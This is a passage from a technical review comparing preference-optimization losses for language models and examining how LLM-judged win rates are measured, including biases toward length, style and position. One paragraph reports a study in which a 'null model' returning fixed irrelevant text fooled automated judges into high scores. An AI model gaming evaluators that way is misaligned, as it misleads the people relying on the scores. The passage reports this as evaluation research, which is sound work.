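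If rewards span a range R, DPO's optimum can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β), but χPO's can multiply it only by about 1 + R/β. With R = 2.2 and β = 0.1, these factors are 3.6 billion and 23. The paper proves that, with enough data, χPO does about as well as any model whose responses the data cover well, whereas DPO needs data that cover every model it might learn. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model class that contains χPO's optimum. Its error bound also contains the factor exp(2R), which is already 22,000 at R = 5.

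The paper's experiment on Reddit summaries compares win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it protects against a small β or overlong training, much as the squared loss does in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

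χPO does not reliably prevent displacement. Its link multiplies the push on each response by 1 + z. Both ratios equal 1 at the start, so χPO's first step has the same direction as DPO's. If both responses then lose probability, the ratios shrink towards zero and the loss turns into DPO's. Apart from the clipping, χPO also belongs to the family covered by Hu and colleagues' theorems.

### When the reference model favours the rejected response

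A positive margin does not put the preferred response ahead, as the first worked example showed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a critique of DPO on this. RLHF's optimum satisfies

log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) = log π₀(y_w) − log π₀(y_l) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative and even the optimal model favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues estimate that this happens for 45.5% of the pairs in one UltraFeedback data set, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when this happens for none of the pairs.

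That conclusion is too strong. With Bradley–Terry preferences and enough labels, DPO's minimum satisfies the same equation whatever the sign of the reference model's log-ratio, and even according to the paper's own appendix, the substitution behind DPO does not depend on that sign. The two methods differ in the paper because it lets DPO's margin grow to infinity while the reward gap stays finite. Unanimous labels cause this whether or not the reference model already favours the right response. The 45.5% figure also needs care because longer responses have lower total probability. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47, and a few dozen extra tokens could produce a gap that large.

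The practical complaint survives: a developer may want the preferred response to come out ahead, and neither DPO nor RLHF promises that. Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimization (CPO) replaces f(m) with f(m − c), where

c = γ · (1/π₀(y_w) + 1/π₀(y_l)).

Taken literally, c is enormous for whole responses. At log-probabilities of −60 and −45 and the chosen γ of 0.25, it is about 3 × 10²⁵, which would give every pair a weight of 1 throughout training. But performance varied with γ, so the experiments probably used rescaled probabilities, such as averages per token.

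CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The lead was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by training it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%. This is good evidence that a correction helps when the starting model is poor. But c is fixed for each pair, so the loss still depends only on the margin, and training can still make both responses less likely.

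### Better preferred responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, changed the data and kept the loss. Their theory treats the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. DPO's optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, the tuned model matches π_w, the distribution of preferred responses, so it can't do better than those responses.

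To test this, they gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
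| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by 2.9 points, and changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. The last three rows also have smaller gaps between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a further comparison in which they held the preferred responses fixed and widened the gap. This added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

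Supervised tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, within a point of DPO trained on both the best and worst responses. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller data set, DPO did better, with 20.9% to supervised tuning's 18.7%.

The responses came from several other models, so training on better preferred responses partly means learning from a better model. The effect is largest on conversation tasks scored by a judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all seven combinations scored between 78.6% and 80.8%. One of the paper's theorems, that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response is absent from the data, also fails for real language models. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, "Yes" gained probability without appearing in the pair.

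Apart from supervised tuning, Pan and colleagues trained only with DPO and its online variant, so they did not compare the effect of data quality with that of the choice of preference loss. Yang and colleagues trained every method on the same preference data, and DPO led IPO by 4.7 points and SLiC-HF by 10.0 on the same benchmark. These gaps are as large as the effect of improving the preferred responses. But once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned each method, DPO and IPO were indistinguishable on summaries.

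## What a win rate judged by a language model shows

The 4.7-point gap between DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, like most of the results so far, is a difference between judged win rates. A judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers one model's response to an opponent's. It costs little to measure and works for requests that have no single correct answer. Whether a gap of a few points means anything depends on the number of prompts, the variation between training runs and the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

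### From two responses to a percentage

An evaluator first chooses the prompts and an opponent. Rafailov and colleagues used human-written summaries as the opponent on one task and the preferred responses from the test data on another. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent, since the same model may win 90% of comparisons with a weak opponent and 20% with a strong one.

The judge reads instructions, the prompt and both responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' setup, GPT-4 wrote one sentence comparing the two responses and then chose A or B, with no option to declare a tie.

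The order of the responses can change the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, sampled two answers to each question from the same model and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the answers were so similar. Evaluators can randomise the order, as Rafailov and colleagues did, or run both orders, count a win only if the same response wins twice, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties.

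The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use the Rao–Kupper model, which assumes that a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. If equally good responses tie half the time, a language model whose responses are better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale wins 47.5% of comparisons, loses 11% and ties the rest. Its win rate is 68% if each tie counts as half a win and 81% if the evaluator drops the ties.

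Three benchmarks fix most of these choices. The usual judge for all three has been a version of GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None | Average score from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | An early version of GPT-4 | Win rate |

MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced, covers eight categories, from writing to mathematics. It can also be run as a pairwise comparison, but papers usually report the score. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes them as a "hard" subset of the Arena's prompts.

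### Why measure a win rate at all

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a win rate is the only kind of evaluation that follows from preference data alone. They ask two things of an evaluation:

1. With one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the score must rise with the probability that the response is preferred.
2. With many prompts and responses, the score must be an average, weighting each prompt by how often it occurs and each response by how often its model produces it.

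The first condition fixes the score of each comparison as h(P), where P is the probability of winning and h is some increasing function. The second makes the overall score the average of h(P). If h(P) = P, that average is the ordinary win rate.

Accuracy on recorded pairs fails the second condition, because the model may almost never produce the recorded responses. The DPO loss fails for the same reason, so likelihood displacement can lower the win rate while the loss improves. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by something other than the loss, such as the win rate.

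The theorem does not specify the prompts, the opponent or h, and these choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer model A's answer to the opponent's on every prompt, while 90% prefer model B's on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half. Both models have a win rate of 60%. B scores higher if h is the log-odds (0.68 against 0.41), but A scores higher if h is the logarithm (−0.51 against −0.65).

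The theorem also takes the preferences as given. In their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained one judge per data set and used it both to relabel the training pairs and to score the results, so its verdicts were correct by definition. Tang and colleagues used the same design in their first comparison of six losses. This design is a sound way to compare training methods, but it cannot show whether a judge such as GPT-4 measures what people prefer.

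### How many prompts a small difference needs

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts. If each of n verdicts is a win or a loss and the true win rate is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge's output is a probability, which varies less than a plain win or loss, so the standard error of the raw win rate is at most 1.8 points. The length-controlled win rate comes from a fitted regression and has a different standard error.

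Comparing two tuned models is harder, because both win rates have sampling error. For two independent sets of 805 verdicts, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. If the true difference is 2 points, the measured difference has only about a 13% chance of being significant at the usual 5% level.

To raise that chance to 80%, each model needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25/δ²

prompts, where δ is the true difference, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Answering the same prompts helps, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on each prompt.

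| True difference | Prompts per model, independent | Prompts, shared by both models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |

An evaluator can also have the judge compare the two tuned models directly. By the standard formula, detecting a true win rate of 52% then takes about 4,900 prompts, and detecting one of 60% takes about 195. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, gives a more cautious figure of 300 for a 60% win rate.

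Evaluating on more prompts does not remove the variation between training runs. If a model's true win rate varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, even with unlimited prompts. Detecting a 2-point difference between two losses with 80% probability would then take about nine runs of each. Zhang and Ranganath recommend several seeds for methods that optimise the win rate directly, because they found that the success of the optimisation affected results more than the choice of objective.

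Reporting the best of many runs adds another bias. If ten settings of β are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors, with a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest measured rate will exceed the true rate by about 2.7 points on average. Testing the chosen setting on fresh prompts removes this bias. A method tuned over ten settings also has an unfair advantage over a method run at its default setting.

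### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

A judge that errs at random pulls every win rate towards 50%. If it names the better response with probability a, a true win rate p becomes

a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p).

A judge that is right 70% of the time turns a true win rate of 60% into 54%. It multiplies all differences between win rates by 0.4, so the ranking of models stays the same, but smaller differences take more prompts to detect. A true difference of 2 points becomes 0.8 points, which takes 6.25 times as many prompts to detect, or about 61,000 per model without pairing.

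Judging errors that favour one model distort the win rate more than errors that affect both models equally. Suppose a second judge favours long answers, and the tuned model writes long ones. The judge picks the better answer 80% of the time when the tuned model wrote it, but only 60% of the time when the opponent did.

| Judge | True win rate 45% | True win rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on both sides | 48% | 52% |
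| Favours the tuned model's style | 58% | 62% |

Both judges are right about 70% of the time. But a model with the favoured style and a true win rate of 45% would score 58%, while a plainer model with a true win rate of 55% would score 52%. More prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't establish that its rankings are right.

### Agreement with people

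Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and inconsistent verdicts, which removes about a third of the votes. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts lowers the rates to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

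The six models ranged from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many comparisons were easy. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two models trained on the same pairs with different losses are usually closely matched, so the relevant figure is 70%.

Rafailov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, on a comparison of this kind. Three systems summarised Reddit posts, and each was compared with a PPO model at its best sampling setting. GPT-4 judged the summaries twice, with different prompts. In the "simple" prompt, the researchers asked which summary better covered the important points. In the "concise" prompt, they also told GPT-4 to penalise irrelevant detail.

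| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO with more random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple instructions | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise instructions | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement with people, simple instructions | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise instructions | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

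The systems rank in the same order in all three rows of win rates, but DPO loses to PPO under the simple instructions and beats it under the concise ones. Part of this 7-point change may be chance, since the human figure is based on 272 responses, with a standard error of 3 points. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the change to GPT-4's tendency to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people do, and they used the concise instructions for their main results.

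GPT-4's win rate for DPO was less accurate with the simple instructions than with the concise ones, even though its judgments of individual pairs agreed with people's slightly more often. If each person independently matches the majority view with the same probability on every pair, two people who agree 65% of the time must each match the majority 77% of the time. GPT-4 would match it 81% of the time with the concise instructions and 87% with the simple ones. A judge can thus be more reliable than a single rater and still pick the wrong winner overall, because its mistakes mostly favor one side.

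### Length

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much length affects win rate by changing only the instructions to the model being tested. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

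P(model preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ · γ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the prompt. The function tanh levels off, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the verdicts. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model's response if both responses were the same length.

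The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also changed rankings. Before the correction, a Mistral model tuned with DPO led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%, and the Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model had 30.0% and GPT-4 had 30.2%.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark can order very different models. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can order two versions of one model that score a few points apart, because ranking a few such pairs in the wrong order would hardly lower the correlation.

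The correction also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey length limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. A loss that only changes how long the answers are could therefore gain several points. The correction can also remove too much. If an answer is longer because it covers more of the question, correcting for length removes credit for some real quality.

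### Style and substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote one model's Arena-Hard answers in several ways and measured how much each change lowered the model's score. Making one important fact wrong in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compared with 63% for compressing the answers and 96% for making them sarcastic and irritating. People would also dislike the sarcasm, and automatic rewriting may have damaged the content of some answers. Still, scores from a judge that deducts so little for a major factual error are weak evidence of accuracy.

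They also compared models before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback. The changes are in points, and every column except Arena-Hard comes from a test with known answers.

| Supervised data before DPO | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

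The judged score rose and world knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. DPO may have made the answers more pleasant to read, which is a real benefit, but the Arena-Hard gains do not show that the models became more knowledgeable.

Feuer and colleagues had four judges score style, correctness and other qualities along with an overall verdict, and found that style correlated almost perfectly with the verdict. However, each judge gave all its ratings at once, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score, rather than good style improving the verdict.

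Judges also often fail to pick the correct answer when the questions are hard. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions scored 56.6% overall, while guessing would score 50%. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces these errors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it was given a solution it had generated separately.

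A response can even score well without addressing the prompt. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard, 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. The length correction raised the null model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 76.9% because its text was short.

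This was a deliberate attack, and plain appeals to the judge won less than 1% of comparisons. Ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce such text by accident. But the result means that a high win rate from an untrusted source proves little until someone reads the responses.

### When the judge also labelled the training data

GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and many papers that train on UltraFeedback also use GPT-4 as the judge. The tuned model may then win because it has learned GPT-4's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with pairs of student models. They trained one student on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash compare the two students.

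The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. After supervised tuning of Mistral-7B on the judges' answers, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, this would mean that each judge gives its own student a win rate of 61.8% and the other student 38.2%.

With DPO, where the judges only labelled pairs of responses, the score fell to 5.2%. That corresponds to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4%, so changing the judge would still move the result by about 5 points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since it was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. It also depends on the models, as there was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 even after supervised tuning.

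Judging with a different model from the same family as the data's source does not fully solve the problem. In the supervised setting, the score was still 8.9% with a judge from the same series as the source, and 2.8% with one from an older series.

When two models are trained with different losses on the same labels, some of this bias cancels in the comparison, but not necessarily all of it. A model trained with a loss that fits the labels more closely will also pick up more of the labeller's preferences, and a judge related to the labeller will score it higher for that.

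### Correcting the judge

Li and colleagues tried several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias, as a judge, towards models trained on its output. Using pairs of answers that people had also judged, they measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured those models than their opponents. The gap was 17.8 points at first. It was 18.3 when the instructions warned the judge, 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 7.3 when the researchers adjusted the verdicts with a separate calibration set.

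*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposes using a panel of different models as the judge. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If all three are biased toward long answers, the panel is too, so a panel helps most when its members come from different model families. Other work, such as *FairJudge* (2026), aims to build a single judge that is less biased and more consistent.

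Most of the measurements above used judges from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far stronger and should catch more factual errors, but their preferences may still be biased. Qian tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model, on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right. Qian then used it to label pairs of short Chinese essays, keeping only those where it chose the same essay after the order was reversed. It preferred the shorter essay in 68% of those pairs.

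DPO passed this preference on to a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After training on 240 pairs, the model wrote essays with a median length of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. A simple length check revealed the problem, but the test on known answers had not. Adding a small supervised term on the preferred essays made the essays longer again. The study used only one judge and eight test prompts, but it shows that a judge can be biased towards short answers as well as long ones.

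Human verdicts on a random subset of prompts can correct the judge's bias, even when its cause is unknown. The evaluator takes the judge's win rate on all prompts and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on the subset. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, but the subset adds sampling error.

With 200 human verdicts and no model judge, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 3.5 percentage points. Adding a judge's verdicts on a very large number of prompts lowers it to 2.7 points if the judge agrees with people 85% of the time. If the judge agrees with people only 70% of the time, as with closely matched systems, the standard error rises to 3.9 points. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight avoids that increase, but even the best weight lowers the error only to 3.2 points. When two losses perform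 almost equally well, a model judge can therefore replace very little of the human labelling.

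## Comparing losses on instruction-following models, small and large

The main test of exponential terms on an instruction-following model came from an automated search. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about 100 loss functions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each one. The loss they singled out, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential losses.

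### A hundred losses written by GPT-4

Lu and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the code and MT-Bench scores of four known losses: the logistic, hinge and squared losses, and a form of KTO, which compares each response with a baseline instead of with the other response in the pair. They then trained the model with each loss GPT-4 proposed and gave it the resulting score before asking for another. Every run started from the same supervised model and made two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.05 and the same learning rate. Each loss had a single run, at settings taken from an established DPO recipe.

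They then tested seven of the best losses on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows five of these, along with the hinge loss and two DPO models. One DPO model is their own, and the other is a published checkpoint trained with the same recipe.

| Loss | Exponential term | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | None | 7.89 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO, published checkpoint | None | 7.81 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
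| Hinge | None | 7.88 | 10.7% | 13.2% |
| DBAQL | Mostly at the start | 7.98 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Half-and-half blend | Always | 7.93 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| DiscoPOP | For positive margins | 7.92 | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| PADLL | None | 7.94 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| AQFL | None | 7.93 | 13.6% | 15.6% |

The standard errors are about 1 point for the win rates and 0.7 for the length-controlled rates.

DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score but scored below both DPO models on AlpacaEval 2. It is also a weaker test of exponential terms than its formula suggests. The logistic loss has a weight of σ(V), where V is the variance of ρ within a batch, and the exponential loss has a weight of 1 − σ(V). The weights are equal at the start, when V = 0. But each device handled two pairs at a time, and when the two values of ρ differ by 4, V is 8 and the exponential loss has a weight of 0.03%. For most of training, DBAQL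 was probably almost the same as DPO with β = 0.056.

The half-and-half blend of the logistic and exponential losses keeps its exponential term throughout. In the earlier batch with one pair at m = −4 and 127 at m = 0, it would give the misordered pair 23% of the weight. The blend's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.0 point below DPO's, which is within the sampling error. The gap was wider against the supervised starting model, where the blend's win rate was 71.8% and DPO's was 78.7%. On Reddit summaries, the blend was also slightly behind, at 86.3% to DPO's 88.3%. These results are not evidence that extra weight on misordered pairs helps, although β = 0.05 may suit the logistic loss better than the blend.

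DiscoPOP's win rate was 2.0 points above DPO's. If the two errors are independent, this lead has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it is about 1.4 standard errors. Its lead in length-controlled win rate was also 2.0 points, or 2.1 standard errors. But the published DPO checkpoint came within 0.1 points of DiscoPOP on that measure, so two DPO models from the same recipe differed by about as much as DiscoPOP and DPO did. On summaries, DiscoPOP scored 87.6%, no better than DPO.

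The first proposal in the search log also suggests how noisy the scores are. It subtracts 0.1 from ρ before applying the logistic loss. With β = 0.05, this shifts the margin by only 0.005 and changes no pair's weight by more than 0.5%, so the loss is practically DPO's. Yet it scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, 0.18 below DPO, which is twice DBAQL's lead over DPO. The three models trained with essentially the same loss scored 7.89, 7.81 and 7.71, a standard deviation of about 0.09. With that much noise, the best of 100 equally good losses would score about 0.23 above their average, and DBAQL scored only 0.18 above the average of these three models.

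The search did not use AlpacaEval 2, but Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from the seven finalists partly because it had done well there and on other later tests. Its results on those tests therefore probably overstate its performance somewhat. PADLL and AQFL, which have no exponential term, did at least as well on AlpacaEval 2. PADLL is the logistic loss with half as much weight on pairs with negative margins, which is nearly the opposite of what the exponential loss does. AQFL mixes the logistic and hinge losses.

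### DiscoPOP pushes the wrong way at first

DiscoPOP's loss is

f(m) = (1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−m)) + s · exp(−m), where s = σ(m/τ) and τ = 0.05.

(One equation in the paper has the sign of the first coefficient reversed, but the next line and the code match this form.) Because τ is small, s rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as m goes from −0.2 to 0.2. The loss is therefore logistic for misordered pairs and exponential for correctly ordered ones. This avoids the huge weight that the exponential loss gives to pairs with very negative margins.

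Near m = 0, the switch between the two losses also affects the slope. Differentiating gives

f′(m) = −(1 − s) · σ(−m) − s · exp(−m) + [s(1 − s)/τ] · [exp(−m) − log(1 + exp(−m))].

The first two terms are the slopes of the two losses, weighted by their shares. The third is positive because raising m shifts weight from the logistic loss to the exponential loss, which has the higher value. At m = 0, s is ½, so s(1 − s)/τ is 5 and the last bracket is 1 − 0.693. The slope is

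f′(0) = −0.25 − 0.5 + 1.534 = 0.784.

DiscoPOP's loss slopes upwards at m = 0, so the first training update lowers the margin and favours the rejected response. This update goes in exactly the opposite direction to DPO's first update on the same batch. It also means that DiscoPOP fails the one condition Tang and colleagues set for a usable loss, which is that it slope downwards at m = 0. The table gives the gradient weights.

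| Loss | m = −4 | m = −0.1 | m = 0 | m = 0.25 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Half-and-half blend | 27.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.018 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.98 | −0.16 | −0.78 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.018 |

DiscoPOP's loss has a local minimum at m = −0.119 and a local maximum at m = 0.072. Training lowers the margins of pairs between these two points and raises all others. If a single margin started at zero and followed the slope in very small steps, it would stop at −0.119 and the model would never learn the preference. Real training can move margins out of this interval because its steps are larger and the pairs share parameters. At β = 0.05, the interval covers only values of ρ between −2.4 and 1.4, a small range for responses hundreds of tokens long.

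Because ρ = m/β, a smaller β widens the trap. At β = 0.01, the trap runs from ρ = −11.9 to ρ = 7.2, and at its lowest point the odds have shifted towards the rejected response by a factor of about 140,000. Lu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01 and the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones. They suspected that the local minimum was the cause, and this calculation supports that explanation.

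DiscoPOP also failed at β = 2.5 and β = 5, where the loss spiked and the model then produced invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gradient near zero was too large. But DiscoPOP's weight there is at most about 0.81 in magnitude, less than the logistic loss gives to a badly misordered pair. Numerical overflow is another possible cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−m) becomes infinite when m falls below about −88. By then s has rounded to zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. A pair reaches this point at ρ = −18 when β = 5, but only at ρ = −1,770 when β = 0.05.

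At β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP scored slightly higher on sentiment than DPO in this experiment. Lu and colleagues propose that the trap helps by catching pairs with unreliable labels. Only 1.35% of the training pairs lay in it. The two reviews in those pairs differed in sentiment by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for other pairs. This is weak evidence, because any loss would tend to give small margins to pairs of similar responses.

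### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who had found DPO and IPO indistinguishable on summaries, also compared eight methods on instruction following. They tuned each method separately, which avoided the bias of a shared β, and put all of them through the same training stages.

ORPO and ASFT originally trained a base model in a single stage, on the sum of a supervised loss and a preference loss. They use no reference model and no β, and they score a response by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the response's average probability per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised loss into a separate first stage. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% for ORPO and from 14.5% to 16.4% for ASFT. DPO scored 23.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied the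 log-odds by a tunable β. In a setup with more supervised data, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

With the stages equalised, the methods still differed in whether they were pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, as every loss f(m) does. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's regardless of the gap between them. With DPO's score s(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and the logistic loss f, the two forms are

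pairwise: f(s(y_w) − s(y_l)); pointwise: f(s(y_w)) + f(−s(y_l)).

A pointwise loss can detect likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, two outcomes had the same pairwise loss. Their pointwise losses differ: 1.00 when the log-probabilities end at −58 and −52, and 1.45 when they end at −70 and −64 and the preferred response has become less likely.

Pointwise losses did worse on the larger model, however. The table gives the best result for each method and comes from the first version of the paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise methods that use a reference model.

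| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B model | Arena-Hard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
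| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

For most methods, the search covered at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, and the whole study took about 651 GPU-days. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled and have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8 points, which reflect the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% and the pointwise ones 22.6%. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, which would happen by chance once in 70 times if the type of method made no difference. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. It also held when averaging each method's three best settings, so it doesn't depend on a single good run. On mathematics problems with known answers, pairwise methods matched or beat pointwise ones with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. In contrast,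 the logistic and squared losses differed by only 1.4 points, or 1.2 standard errors, on the 8-billion-parameter model.

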